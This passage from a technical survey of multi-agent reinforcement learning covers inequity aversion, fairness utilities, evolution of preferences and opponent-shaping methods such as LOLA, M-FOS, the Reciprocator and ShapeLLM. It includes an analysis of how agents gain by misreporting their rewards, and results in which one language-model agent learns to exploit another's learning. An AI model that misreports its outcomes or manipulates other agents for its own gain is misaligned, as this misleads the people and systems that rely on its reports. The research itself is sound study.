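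These comparisons only make sense if every agent's reward is on the same scale. Suppose we double the richest agent's recorded rewards, so that its trace is 20 instead of 10. Each poorer agent is now 18 behind and loses 5/4 × 18 = 22.5 instead of 10, even though nothing in the game has changed. A selfish agent would behave the same way on either scale, because doubling all its rewards doesn't change which policy earns most.

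This problem doesn't appear in Cleanup and Harvest because an apple is worth 1 to every agent. *Fairness over Equality* tested a version of Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. The inequity-averse agents in the low-reward group stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the apples.

The penalty is badly suited to this case, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all ten agents behave identically and each eats one apple every ten steps. With the α of 3 used in that experiment, a low-reward agent receives an average of 0.05 per step and loses about 30 times as much, 1.5 per step, for being behind. The formula doesn't favor standing still, since eating would narrow the gap. A likely explanation is that the penalty depends mostly on what the other agents eat, so it masks the small reward from the agent's own apples.

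The proposed remedy is to measure each agent against its own best and worst results so far:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

Doubling an agent's units leaves this fraction unchanged because it doubles both the top and the bottom. In the experiments, both groups harvested actively and attacked each other less under the revised method. However, that method also gave the two groups different hand-chosen penalty weights and restricted which agents could share information, so the results don't show how much the rescaling contributed. Rescaling can also make an agent look fully satisfied after a small gain if others have always kept it away from the apples, because its maximum is low.

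Rewarding agents on different scales does less damage when the penalties for inequity are weak. Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 instead of 1 for two of five agents in Cleanup. Inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards kept cooperating, and the lowest-earning agent still earned 117 per episode. The two agents with higher-value apples ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high. The agents could observe this difference but didn't correct it, probably because tuning had selected a weak penalty.

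### Aversion to being ahead in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm in which each agent learns from 24 copies of itself playing separate games at once. Ordinary A3C agents failed to find good outcomes in either game.

When all five agents were averse to earning more than the others, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high collective return. Aversion to earning less than the others didn't help.

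An agent in the orchard can reduce its penalty for being ahead by cleaning, because this makes more apples grow for the others. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents find this solution quickly through trial and error. An agent that is averse to being behind has a reason to fine free riders, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. A free rider can also avoid fines by keeping away from the agent that imposes them.

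The β penalty works only if most of the group has it. Hughes and colleagues give a simplified argument based on short-term payoffs. Suppose a defector earns d, a cooperator earns c, which is less than d, and a share s of a large group cooperates. A defector is then s(d − c) above the average. If it pays a penalty of β times this amount, its utility is

d − βs(d − c)

This is lower than c only when the product βs is above 1. With β = 2, for example, cooperating is immediately better for the agent only if more than half the group is already cooperating. In a group of selfish agents, a lone agent with this preference is unlikely to earn more reward than the others.

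The β in this argument isn't comparable with the 0.05 in the experiments, where each apple stays in the trace and adds to the penalty at later steps too. With β = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, eating an apple adds about 0.4 in total to the penalty of an agent that stays ahead of everyone. If β were above about 0.12, the added penalty would exceed the reward for the apple. Mohamed and colleagues ran into this problem in Cleanup, where agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating, so the tuning procedure had to use a weak one.

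Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". One reason is that the β term in the formula leaves out richer agents. Suppose a selfish free rider has a trace of 10, an agent averse to being ahead has 4, and three others have 0. The agent's penalty is 0.05/4 × 12 = 0.15, and it would be the same if the free rider had a trace of 4 or 100. The agent therefore has the same reason to clean for the poorer agents however rich the free rider is, but the apples go to whoever is in the orchard, including the free rider. The protection that this preference gave in the two-player prisoner's dilemma doesn't carry over to a larger group.

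### Aversion to being behind in Harvest

In Harvest, the results were reversed. Aversion to being ahead improved the outcome only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Aversion to being behind led to a much larger improvement, and one such agent among five was enough. That agent fined the others for taking too many apples, and they learned to hold back. (Jaques and colleagues later used the method's scores, 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, as a benchmark for the influence reward.)

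In the example with five traces, a poorer agent benefits from fining the richest. If we ignore fading during that step, the fine changes the traces from 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2 to −40, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The agent that fired loses 1 in reward for the hit, but its penalty falls from 10 to about 4.3, so it is better off overall. The other three poorer agents gain more, because their penalties fall from 10 to about 0.5 and they lose no reward. The fined agent loses 50, and if it is also averse to being behind, it incurs a further penalty of about 209.

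Hughes and colleagues use another short-term argument to explain why a few such agents can be enough. When most agents defect, cooperators are far behind the average and have a strong motive to punish. If the fines fall mainly on defectors, cooperating can become the better choice even when few others cooperate. As cooperation spreads, the gap and the punishment both shrink. Aversion to being behind can therefore start cooperation, while aversion to being ahead mainly sustains cooperation that is already common. The argument assumes that fines hit defectors more than cooperators, but the penalty itself does not guarantee this.

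Fines also suit Harvest better than Cleanup because an agent in Harvest only has to stop taking too many apples, and it is fined when and where it does so. The penalty for being ahead is a noisier signal in Harvest because it depends on the exact arrangement of the remaining apples, which changes quickly.

The group eats many more apples but loses much of their value to fines, since a single hit cancels the reward from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient" and compare it to experiments in which people pay to punish one another.

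The preference can also lead an agent to destroy rewards when nobody benefits. In a small test game, two agents sit in separate rooms, and one room has twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the other agent's uneaten apples. A selfish agent has no reason to press it, but agents averse to being behind pressed it. In another version, an agent could press a button to give its own uneaten apples to an agent that had none. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents.

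### What an agent can gain by misreporting its reward

In these experiments, the simulator supplies every trace, so agents can't misreport their rewards. If they had to report the rewards themselves, a selfish agent would often gain by reporting less than it earned.

An agent's report changes only the other agents' learning rewards, and so what they do. The agent's own penalties depend on its true trace and the others' reports. If the agent with a trace of 10 reports 2, the penalty of each poorer agent falls from 10 to 0, and none of them has a reason to fine the richer agent. A lie that prevents one fine saves the agent 50, as much as it would earn from 50 apples.

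The agent can gain more by claiming an even lower reward. If it reports −10, each of the others appears to be 12 ahead and loses 0.15. This gives agents that are averse to being ahead a reason to clean or leave apples for it. Reporting too high a reward would only attract fines.

If every agent under-reports its rewards, each sees itself as ahead of the others and loses its motive to police them in Harvest. Aversion to unequal rewards would then stop working in that game, where a single honest agent was enough to make it work.

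The rescaled traces in *Fairness over Equality* limit how poor an agent can claim to be, because the lowest possible report is 0. But the method relies on agents telling visible neighbours how well they are doing, and on those neighbours passing the reports to agents further away. When an agent receives several reports about the same distant agent, it keeps the most recent one. The method does not check whether reports are true, so a false report could spread through the group, or a neighbour could alter a report about another agent.

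Honesty is therefore a problem mainly between agents with different owners, since a developer that trains all the agents can read their rewards directly.

### Why the timing of the penalty matters

To learn from the delayed damage in Harvest, an agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused it, a problem called temporal credit assignment. Inequity aversion can make this easier because an agent that takes too much soon gets ahead of the others and receives a penalty or a fine while it is still overharvesting.

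Hughes and colleagues tested whether the timing of the inequity penalty matters by delaying it. In Cleanup, the delay removed the advantage in collective return that agents averse to being ahead had shown. In Harvest, effective policing developed only when the penalty for being behind coincided with overharvesting.

The result supports the idea that the penalty helps by arriving soon after the action responsible. If the method worked only by making unequal outcomes less attractive, a moderate delay should have had little effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 20 steps late still counts for about 82 per cent of its original value. The delay would only slightly weaken the agents' incentive to avoid inequality, but it would make it harder for them to learn which actions caused it.

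The experiment doesn't show whether the delayed agents did worse because they lost a useful signal, because the delayed penalty misled them, or both. The penalty could mislead an agent that eats several apples, walks to the river and receives the penalty while it is cleaning, which would discourage the behaviour that the group needs.

### A re-test with larger groups

Mohamed and colleagues retested the 2018 method in October 2026 using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a newer learning algorithm. The agents saw the whole map and had access to each other's true rewards. The table gives average collective returns over eight runs.

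| Game | Agents | Own reward only | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 3 | 373 | 820 |
| Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 313 | 345 |
| Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

The five-agent result in Cleanup is convincing. Inequity aversion nearly quadrupled the total reward, and the poorest agent received 96 instead of 5. With seven agents, the advantage almost disappeared and was small compared with the variation between runs.

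In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents fired at one another instead of policing overconsumption. Their average total reward was equivalent to about 38 hits per episode with no apples eaten. The runs varied so much that the 95 per cent interval extends from about −6,500 to 2,600, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Still, the results show that fines don't reliably lead to restraint. *Fairness over Equality* found that inequity aversion improved outcomes in a ten-agent Harvest where apples were worth the same to everyone. In that version, the beam removes an agent for 25 steps but takes away no reward, so exchanges of fire may reduce the group's total less.

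Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the traces cause part of the problem in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner may soon have apples to eat. They didn't test this explanation separately, but agents using estimated rewards and a forecast of future rewards did better in the five-agent game.

### Combining altruism and fairness over future returns

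The altruism-and-fairness method developed by Wei and colleagues replaces past rewards with the returns that agents go on to earn. Their paper went online in July 2026 but has a 2022 conference heading, so the experiments are probably older than the posting. For two agents, the utility is

u = (wR_own^ρ + (1 − w)R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R_own and R_other are the discounted returns from the current step onwards. The weight w sets how much the agent's own return counts, and ρ sets how well a high return for one agent can make up for a low return for the other. With ρ = 1, the utility is the weighted sum that prosocial agents use. As ρ falls, the lower return matters more, and for very negative values of ρ the utility depends almost entirely on it. (In the formula, ρ = 1 means no concern for inequality, although the paper states that ρ = 0 does.) When returns are negative, the method calculates the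 utility of gains and losses separately.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table applies these values to some invented returns.

| Own return | Other's return | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | Utility with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 62 | 54.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 16.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 38 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.2 |

With the weighted sum, the agent would prefer to give everything away, which can leave one agent doing all the work. Setting ρ = 0.2 makes that outcome much less attractive, but the agent still doesn't aim for an equal split. If the total were fixed at 100, it would prefer to keep about 26 and give the other agent 74. When both agents have this preference, each wants to do more for the other, and both have a reason to clean.

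Using future returns also helps with credit assignment. During training, the method uses the rewards that both agents received after each action, so an agent that cleans the river gets credit for apples that either agent eats later. Like inequity aversion, this requires access to both agents' realised rewards.

Wei and colleagues trained inequity-averse pairs in both games, as well as selfish pairs and pairs trained on their average reward. All the Cleanup results except the row for standard Cleanup come from the harder version, where cleaning fails half the time.

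| Measure | Inequity aversion | Altruism and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, total reward per step | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Cleanup, equality of rewards | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Cleanup, cleaning actions per step | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Cleanup, equality of cleaning work | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Cleanup, runs in which both cleaned | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Standard Cleanup, runs in which both cleaned | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
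| Harvest, total reward per step | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Harvest, equality of rewards | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In the harder version of Cleanup, inequity-averse pairs shared rewards more evenly than selfish pairs but cleaned no more. Their harvest was small, and the free rider mostly left some apples for the cleaner. The altruism-and-fairness agents cleaned more and got more reward from each cleaning action. Their lead was smaller in the standard game, where cleaning always worked.

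In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned less than the selfish pair, which scored 0.49. The altruism-and-fairness pair collected apples at a steady rate throughout the episode, while the others depleted the supply. This pair also tended not to use fines, which avoids the waste in the five-agent game. However, each Harvest score comes from a single training run.

The comparison is probably not a fair test of inequity aversion at its best. Hughes and colleagues designed and tested their method with five agents, and Wei and colleagues don't state the α and β values they used for their baseline. Those weights make a large difference, as the agents that stopped eating in Cleanup show.

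The new utility is less sensitive to units. Doubling the units of the other agent's reward raises its effective weight from 0.70 to only 0.73 when ρ is 0.2, compared with 0.82 in a weighted sum. But the new utility offers less protection against free riders. An agent would rather clean for a selfish partner than let the orchard stay empty, because its utility is 16.8 when it earns nothing and its partner earns 100, but 0 when neither earns anything.

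## Using a known reward function to predict and shape another learner

The agents in the previous two sections use other agents' rewards to change their own objectives. An agent that maximises only its own reward can still use another agent's reward function for prediction. This can help when others respond to its preferences or when it can affect what they learn.

### When others can see an agent's preferences

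In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) asked which preferences survive, depending on whether individuals can see each other's preferences. In their model, random pairs from a large population play the same symmetric game. Each individual acts on its own preferences, which may differ from the game's payoffs, but the payoffs determine which preferences spread. An outcome is stable if a small group of newcomers with different preferences can't earn more than the incumbents.

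If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if both players used it. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could get a higher payoff by switching alone.

To see why observability matters, suppose everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections and earns 1. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any action is a best response for them. They defect against incumbents and earn 1, but when they recognise each other they cooperate and earn 3. They earn more on average than the incumbents, so mutual defection isn't stable. By the same argument, everyone hunting hare isn't stable in the Stag Hunt.

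If preferences are hidden, newcomers can't recognise each other, and incumbents can't treat them differently. In a population of cooperators, a newcomer that prefers to defect earns 5 from everyone it meets, so its preferences spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also showed that when preferences are hidden, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switches alone earns less, is stable. In the Stag Hunt, both players hunting hare is one such equilibrium.

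Efficiency is necessary for stability with observable preferences, but not sufficient. For example, in a population of agents averse only to being ahead (α = 0, β = 0.6), each agent cooperates with any partner that cooperates more than half the time. Newcomers who cooperate with these agents 60 per cent of the time earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, while the incumbents earn 3 from each other. β must be exactly 0.4 to keep such newcomers out, because the agents then cooperate only with a partner that is certain to cooperate.

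The theory covers symmetric two-player games in which players already play an equilibrium for their preferences and can't fake those preferences. For outcomes in which players don't randomise, the results mostly hold when observation of preferences is nearly perfect or nearly absent, except that even a tiny chance of seeing preferences can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium.

The larger limit in applying this model to reinforcement learning is that its preferences evolve, whereas a designer normally fixes an agent's reward function. The theorem implies that observability changes which reward functions do well, not that selfish agents will cooperate once they can see each other's rewards.

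### How LOLA works

A LOLA agent maximizes only its own reward, but it chooses its policy partly to influence what the other agent learns next. This approach is called opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) derived LOLA for two agents in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ determine the two agents' policies. V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected discounted returns, each of which depends on both policies. ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, the direction in which changing θ₁ raises a quantity fastest.

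1. An independent learner moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its return, by a step of size δ: Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
2. A LOLA agent maximises the return it will have after the other agent's next learning step: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. If that step is small, this return is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
4. The LOLA agent predicts the step by treating the other agent as an independent learner with step size η: Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. **The other agent's return, and so its reward, enters here.**
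5. Substituting this prediction and taking the gradient with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns. Together they push agent 1 towards policies that teach agent 2 to do what benefits agent 1. (Foerster and colleagues simplify the last step by treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed when they take the gradient.)

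The extra LOLA term doesn't favour cooperation in every game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 + p by defecting when its partner cooperates with probability p. If agent 1 cooperates more, agent 2 learns to defect faster, so the term pushes agent 1 further towards defection.

The term favours cooperation when agents can respond to earlier moves. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a random half of the rounds. Agent 1 cooperates with probability 0.5 + x/2 if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and 0.5 − x/2 if agent 2 defected. At x = 0 agent 1 ignores agent 2's moves, and at x = 1 it plays tit-for-tat, copying agent 2's last move.

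Agent 1 cooperates half the time whatever x is, so its average payoff doesn't depend on x, and an independent learner has no reason to change x. But if agent 2 becomes slightly more cooperative, agent 2's average payoff changes at a rate of 3.5x − 1.5. Agent 2 therefore learns to defect when x is below about 0.43 and to cooperate when x is above that. Agent 1 benefits if agent 2 cooperates, so the LOLA term increases x. Agent 1 needs to know agent 2's payoffs to calculate this effect.

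### Estimating the policy but not the reward

The exact version of LOLA needs agent 2's policy parameters and enough knowledge of its reward function to calculate V₂ and its derivatives. In larger games, agents estimate these derivatives from episodes they have played. The estimate of ∇₁∇₂V₂ multiplies each reward agent 2 received by terms for both agents' actions up to that step. This version still needs agent 2's policy parameters, but it uses the rewards agent 2 received instead of knowledge of its reward function.

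Foerster and colleagues then removed the need for access to agent 2's parameters by using what they call opponent modelling. Agent 1 observes agent 2's actions and finds the parameters that make those actions most probable. It uses this estimate in place of θ₂ in the update, and keeps refitting it to recent behaviour because agent 2 is still learning.

With opponent modelling, LOLA no longer needs access to agent 2's policy parameters, but it still needs access to agent 2's rewards, which remain in the formula. The opponent model predicts what agent 2 will do in a given situation, but it doesn't infer agent 2's rewards or goals, which is a separate problem.

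### Results in the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game

In Foerster and colleagues' iterated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Agents remember the previous round. The table gives averages over 50 training runs.

| Pair | Reward per round, exact derivatives | Reward per round, sampled episodes |
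|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.06 | −1.17 |

LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81 per cent probability when trained with exact derivatives and 66 per cent when trained on sampled episodes. They learned to reciprocate although each was trained to maximise only its own reward.

An agent earned more reward with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever of the two the other agent used. Against an independent learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28, while another independent learner earned −1.99 in the same set of experiments. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent earned −1.04 and an independent learner earned −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version of LOLA, which predicts the learning step of a LOLA agent instead of an independent learner. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than ordinary LOLA did,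 so they found no incentive to add further levels of prediction.

The coin game is a harder test because each agent is a neural network that moves around a grid. One agent is red and the other blue, and coins of either colour appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. To cooperate, each agent must leave the other's coins alone, because they average 0 points if both pick up every coin they can.

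Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they used opponent modelling to estimate those parameters from observed actions, they did so only about 60 per cent of the time, and training was less stable. Many different sets of network weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't determine the other's true parameters from its actions, and errors in the estimate carry over into the predicted learning step.

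The coin game doesn't test how hard it is to find out the other agent's rewards. Both agents can see who picks up which coin, and the scoring rule is the same for both, so either could work out the other's reward.

### A game in which shaping makes both agents worse off

Letcher and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, used a small game called the tandem game to show a failure of LOLA. Agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and each tries to minimise a loss:

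L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

An independent learner changes its number until its own gradient is zero. Both agents' gradients are 2(x + y) − 2, so both stop when x + y = 1. Their joint loss, 2(x + y)² − 2(x + y), is then 0.

LOLA adds the effect of x on agent 2's learning. If y rises, agent 1's loss rises at a rate of 2(x + y). If x rises, agent 2's gradient rises at a rate of 2, so agent 2 lowers y by more at its next step. With a look-ahead rate of η, agent 1's gradient becomes

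2(x + y) − 2 − η × 2(x + y) × 2

Setting η = 0.1 gives 1.6(x + y) − 2, which is zero when x + y = 1.25. Agent 2 makes the same calculation, so the agents settle there, with a joint loss of 2 × 1.5625 − 2.5 = 0.625. Restoring the part of the gradient that Foerster and colleagues left out raises x + y to about 1.33 and the joint loss to about 0.89. A higher look-ahead rate also increases the joint loss. At η = 0.25, the original term leads to x + y = 2 and a joint loss of 4.

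Each agent increases its own number because it expects the other to back down. Neither backs down, because both are LOLA agents. Each knows the other's loss function exactly but is wrong about how the other learns, so better access to rewards wouldn't help.

If only agent 1 uses LOLA and both agents have the same learning rate, x + y settles at about 1.11, but x keeps rising and y keeps falling. Agent 1's loss then falls and agent 2's rises, both without limit. An agent can therefore have a strong incentive to start shaping even though both lose when both do it. Letcher and colleagues' remedy keeps the shaping term but reduces it near points where ordinary learning would come to rest. Their method still uses both agents' losses.

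### Removing LOLA's other assumptions

Later methods have removed several of LOLA's requirements, but the other agent's reward has been harder to do without.

In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA's result depends on how the parameters encode a policy. With one parameter for each situation, LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They then changed the encoding so that a step in one parameter also shifted behaviour in every other situation. The agents could still represent the same policies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. This is a serious problem for opponent modelling, where an agent has to choose an encoding for another agent's policy but can observe only that agent's behaviour.

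Their method, POLA, measures the size of a learning step by how much behaviour changes. Agent 1 looks for a new policy π₁′ that minimises

L₁(π₁′, π₂′) + cD(π₁, π₁′)

Here D measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and c sets the penalty for changing them. Agent 1 predicts π₂′ by assuming that agent 2 minimises its own loss L₂ with a similar penalty. Two encodings of the same policies now lead to the same new policies, provided the problem has a single best solution. Solving the problem exactly is usually impractical, so POLA approximates the solution with repeated gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues report that these approximations learn reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including with opponent modelling. POLA still uses L₂, so it needs the other agent's rewards as much as LOLA does.

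*LOQA* (Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, and uses this simpler assumption instead of predicting a gradient step. A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and then follows its policy. The LOQA agent tries to change the other agent's Q-values, so it doesn't need that agent's parameters or learning step, but it has to estimate the Q-values from that agent's rewards.

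*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this further. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better it is for that agent than the average outcome in the same situation. The method makes the learning agent more likely to choose actions with a high advantage for the other agent if recent events have been good for the learning agent, and less likely if they have been bad. The learning agent no longer needs to differentiate through a model of the other agent's policy, but it still needs the other agent's rewards to calculate that agent's advantage.

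Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) trains one agent, the shaper, by treating a whole series of another agent's learning steps as one long game. The shaper learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it high returns over the series, and its objective contains only its own return. To learn this, it has to play against the same kind of learner many times, with the learner reset to its starting point each time. This is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with an agent that belongs to someone else.

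### Reciprocator and influence on another agent's return

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, proposed the Reciprocator, an agent that responds in kind to the effect others have on its return. It acts to raise its partner's return after helpful actions and lower it after harmful ones, so that the partner's own learning algorithm comes to favor helpful actions. It does this without predicting the partner's learning steps or modeling its policy parameters.

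The method first measures influence. Agent i's influence on agent j is j's expected return given what i actually did, minus j's expected return if i had acted as it usually does:

I(i→j) = Qⱼ(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) Qⱼ(s, a with aᵢ′ in place of aᵢ)

The sum averages over the actions aᵢ′ that agent i might have taken in situation s, weighted by their probability under its policy πᵢ. All other agents' actions stay the same.

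The Reciprocator, r, then keeps a running balance of what it owes its partner:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + I(i→r) − I(r→i)

The balance rises when the partner helps the Reciprocator and falls when the Reciprocator helps the partner. At each step, the Reciprocator gets an extra reward of B(t − 1) × I(r→i). This reward is positive if the Reciprocator helps a partner with a positive balance or harms a partner with a negative one.

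The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections shows how the account works. Suppose both agents normally cooperate half the time and only the current round's payoffs count. The partner defects in round 1, and the Reciprocator defects in round 2.

| Round | Reciprocator | Partner | I(i→r) | I(r→i) | Balance afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | −1.5 | 2 | −3.5 | 0 |
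| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 5.25 |

In round 1, the Reciprocator earns 0 instead of an expected 1.5, so the partner's influence on it is −1.5. Its cooperation raises the partner's payoff from an expected 3 to 5. In round 2, the Reciprocator defects and receives an extra reward of 5.25, whereas cooperating would have brought −5.25. This single retaliation returns the balance to zero, and the Reciprocator has no further motive to punish.

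This measure of influence differs from a reward based on how much other agents' behaviour changes. Zhou and colleagues object that a change in another agent's action probabilities could be good or bad for either agent, so rewarding the size of the change doesn't favour cooperation. Their own measure can be positive or negative, but it requires more information. The Reciprocator observes the full state and every agent's actions and realised rewards, and uses the rewards to learn both agents' Q-values.

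The method also makes a common unit necessary again. If the partner's payoffs in the example were recorded at twice the scale, the balance would be −5.5 after round 1 and −0.5 after round 2, so the score would no longer be settled. In LOLA, doubling the other agent's rewards has the same effect as doubling the look-ahead rate η. A partner that always reported a reward of 0 would appear unaffected by anything the Reciprocator did, so the extra reward would vanish and the Reciprocator would become an ordinary selfish learner.

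Zhou and colleagues tested the method in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used. The table shows the results when different agents played against an independent learner.

| Agent | Its own reward per round | Independent learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another independent learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

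M-FOS earned the most by exploiting its partner. The Reciprocator brought the independent learner close to full cooperation, and both earned nearly the mutual cooperation payoff of −1. M-FOS earned only slightly more than the Reciprocator when they played each other (−0.98 against −1.06).

These results came from exact calculations of expected returns. When the agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator still made an independent learner more cooperative, but its own cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the method measures influence. Once the partner cooperates predictably, another act of cooperation is no better than expected, so its measured influence falls to zero. The game's own rewards then dominate, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner responds by defecting, which makes its actions informative again and restores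 the Reciprocator's incentive to reciprocate.

In the coin game, a Reciprocator taught an independent learner to collect more of its own coins. M-FOS reached coins first and so mostly prevented the learner from learning. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, which Zhou and colleagues compare with about 2 for LOLA with opponent modelling. The comparison is loose because their version has two coins on the grid at a time, one of each colour, while Foerster and colleagues' has only one.

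A Reciprocator's designer adds a reward for reciprocity, so the agent isn't purely selfish. When both agents have this extra reward, they are playing a different game from the original dilemma, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The results against independent learners are better evidence of shaping because the partner's reward is unchanged. The designer also has to set the strength of the extra reward by hand, and the experiments cover only pairs of agents.

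### Shaping language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another through its moves in a game. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D".

The two copies learned on different schedules. They played a game for 20 rounds, and then the opponent updated its parameters to increase its own reward. The shaper updated its parameters only after five of these cycles, using its total reward over all 100 rounds. It could therefore learn that sacrificing reward early on changed what the opponent did later. Both prompts listed the last moves, and the shaper's also included a running count of every earlier outcome.

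Training lasted 200 to 300 such cycles, after which each pair played 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round, over five training runs with a shaper and five or ten without.

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
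| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper got nearly the maximum, while its opponent could have got at least 1 a round by always defecting. An independent learner did better against LOLA than against another independent learner, but it did far worse against this shaper. During training the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

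In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, two independent learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied between runs. The shaper made its opponent swerve almost every time.

The same method led to cooperation when cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff. In the Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of runs without a shaper ended with both players hunting hare, while runs with one consistently ended with both hunting stag. In the last game in the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and both players learned to cooperate. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected, just as opponents exploit a lone prosocial agent in a prisoner's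 dilemma.

Extra information alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Giving an ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes within each 20-round game made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the result depended on the labels for the opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's initial behaviour. The better-informed player led 2.60 to 1.38 with one set of labels and trailed 1.00 to 3.00 with the other, whereas the shaper won with both. The shaper also exploited opponents whether they started out more or less cooperative, and its advantage in the prisoner's dilemma shrank only to 3.50 against 0.53 when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table.

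The shaper learned only from its own reward, but its prompt stated both players' payoffs for every outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test a version that hid the opponent's payoffs, so their experiments don't show how much the shaper needed to know about them. A shaper trained over enough repetitions might not need this information, since it can observe how the opponent's moves change after each update.

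The opponent was also easy to shape. Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and type of opponent, but kept the opponent's settings largely fixed. The opponent had a low learning rate and no added incentive to explore, so once it almost always cooperated, it would rarely have defected and learned that defecting gave a higher reward.

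## Inferring rewards that cannot be observed

Most of the methods described so far use other agents' rewards. When those rewards are private, an agent can often still watch what the others do and what happens to them. It can try to infer from this what they want, or estimate how much reward they receive.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function

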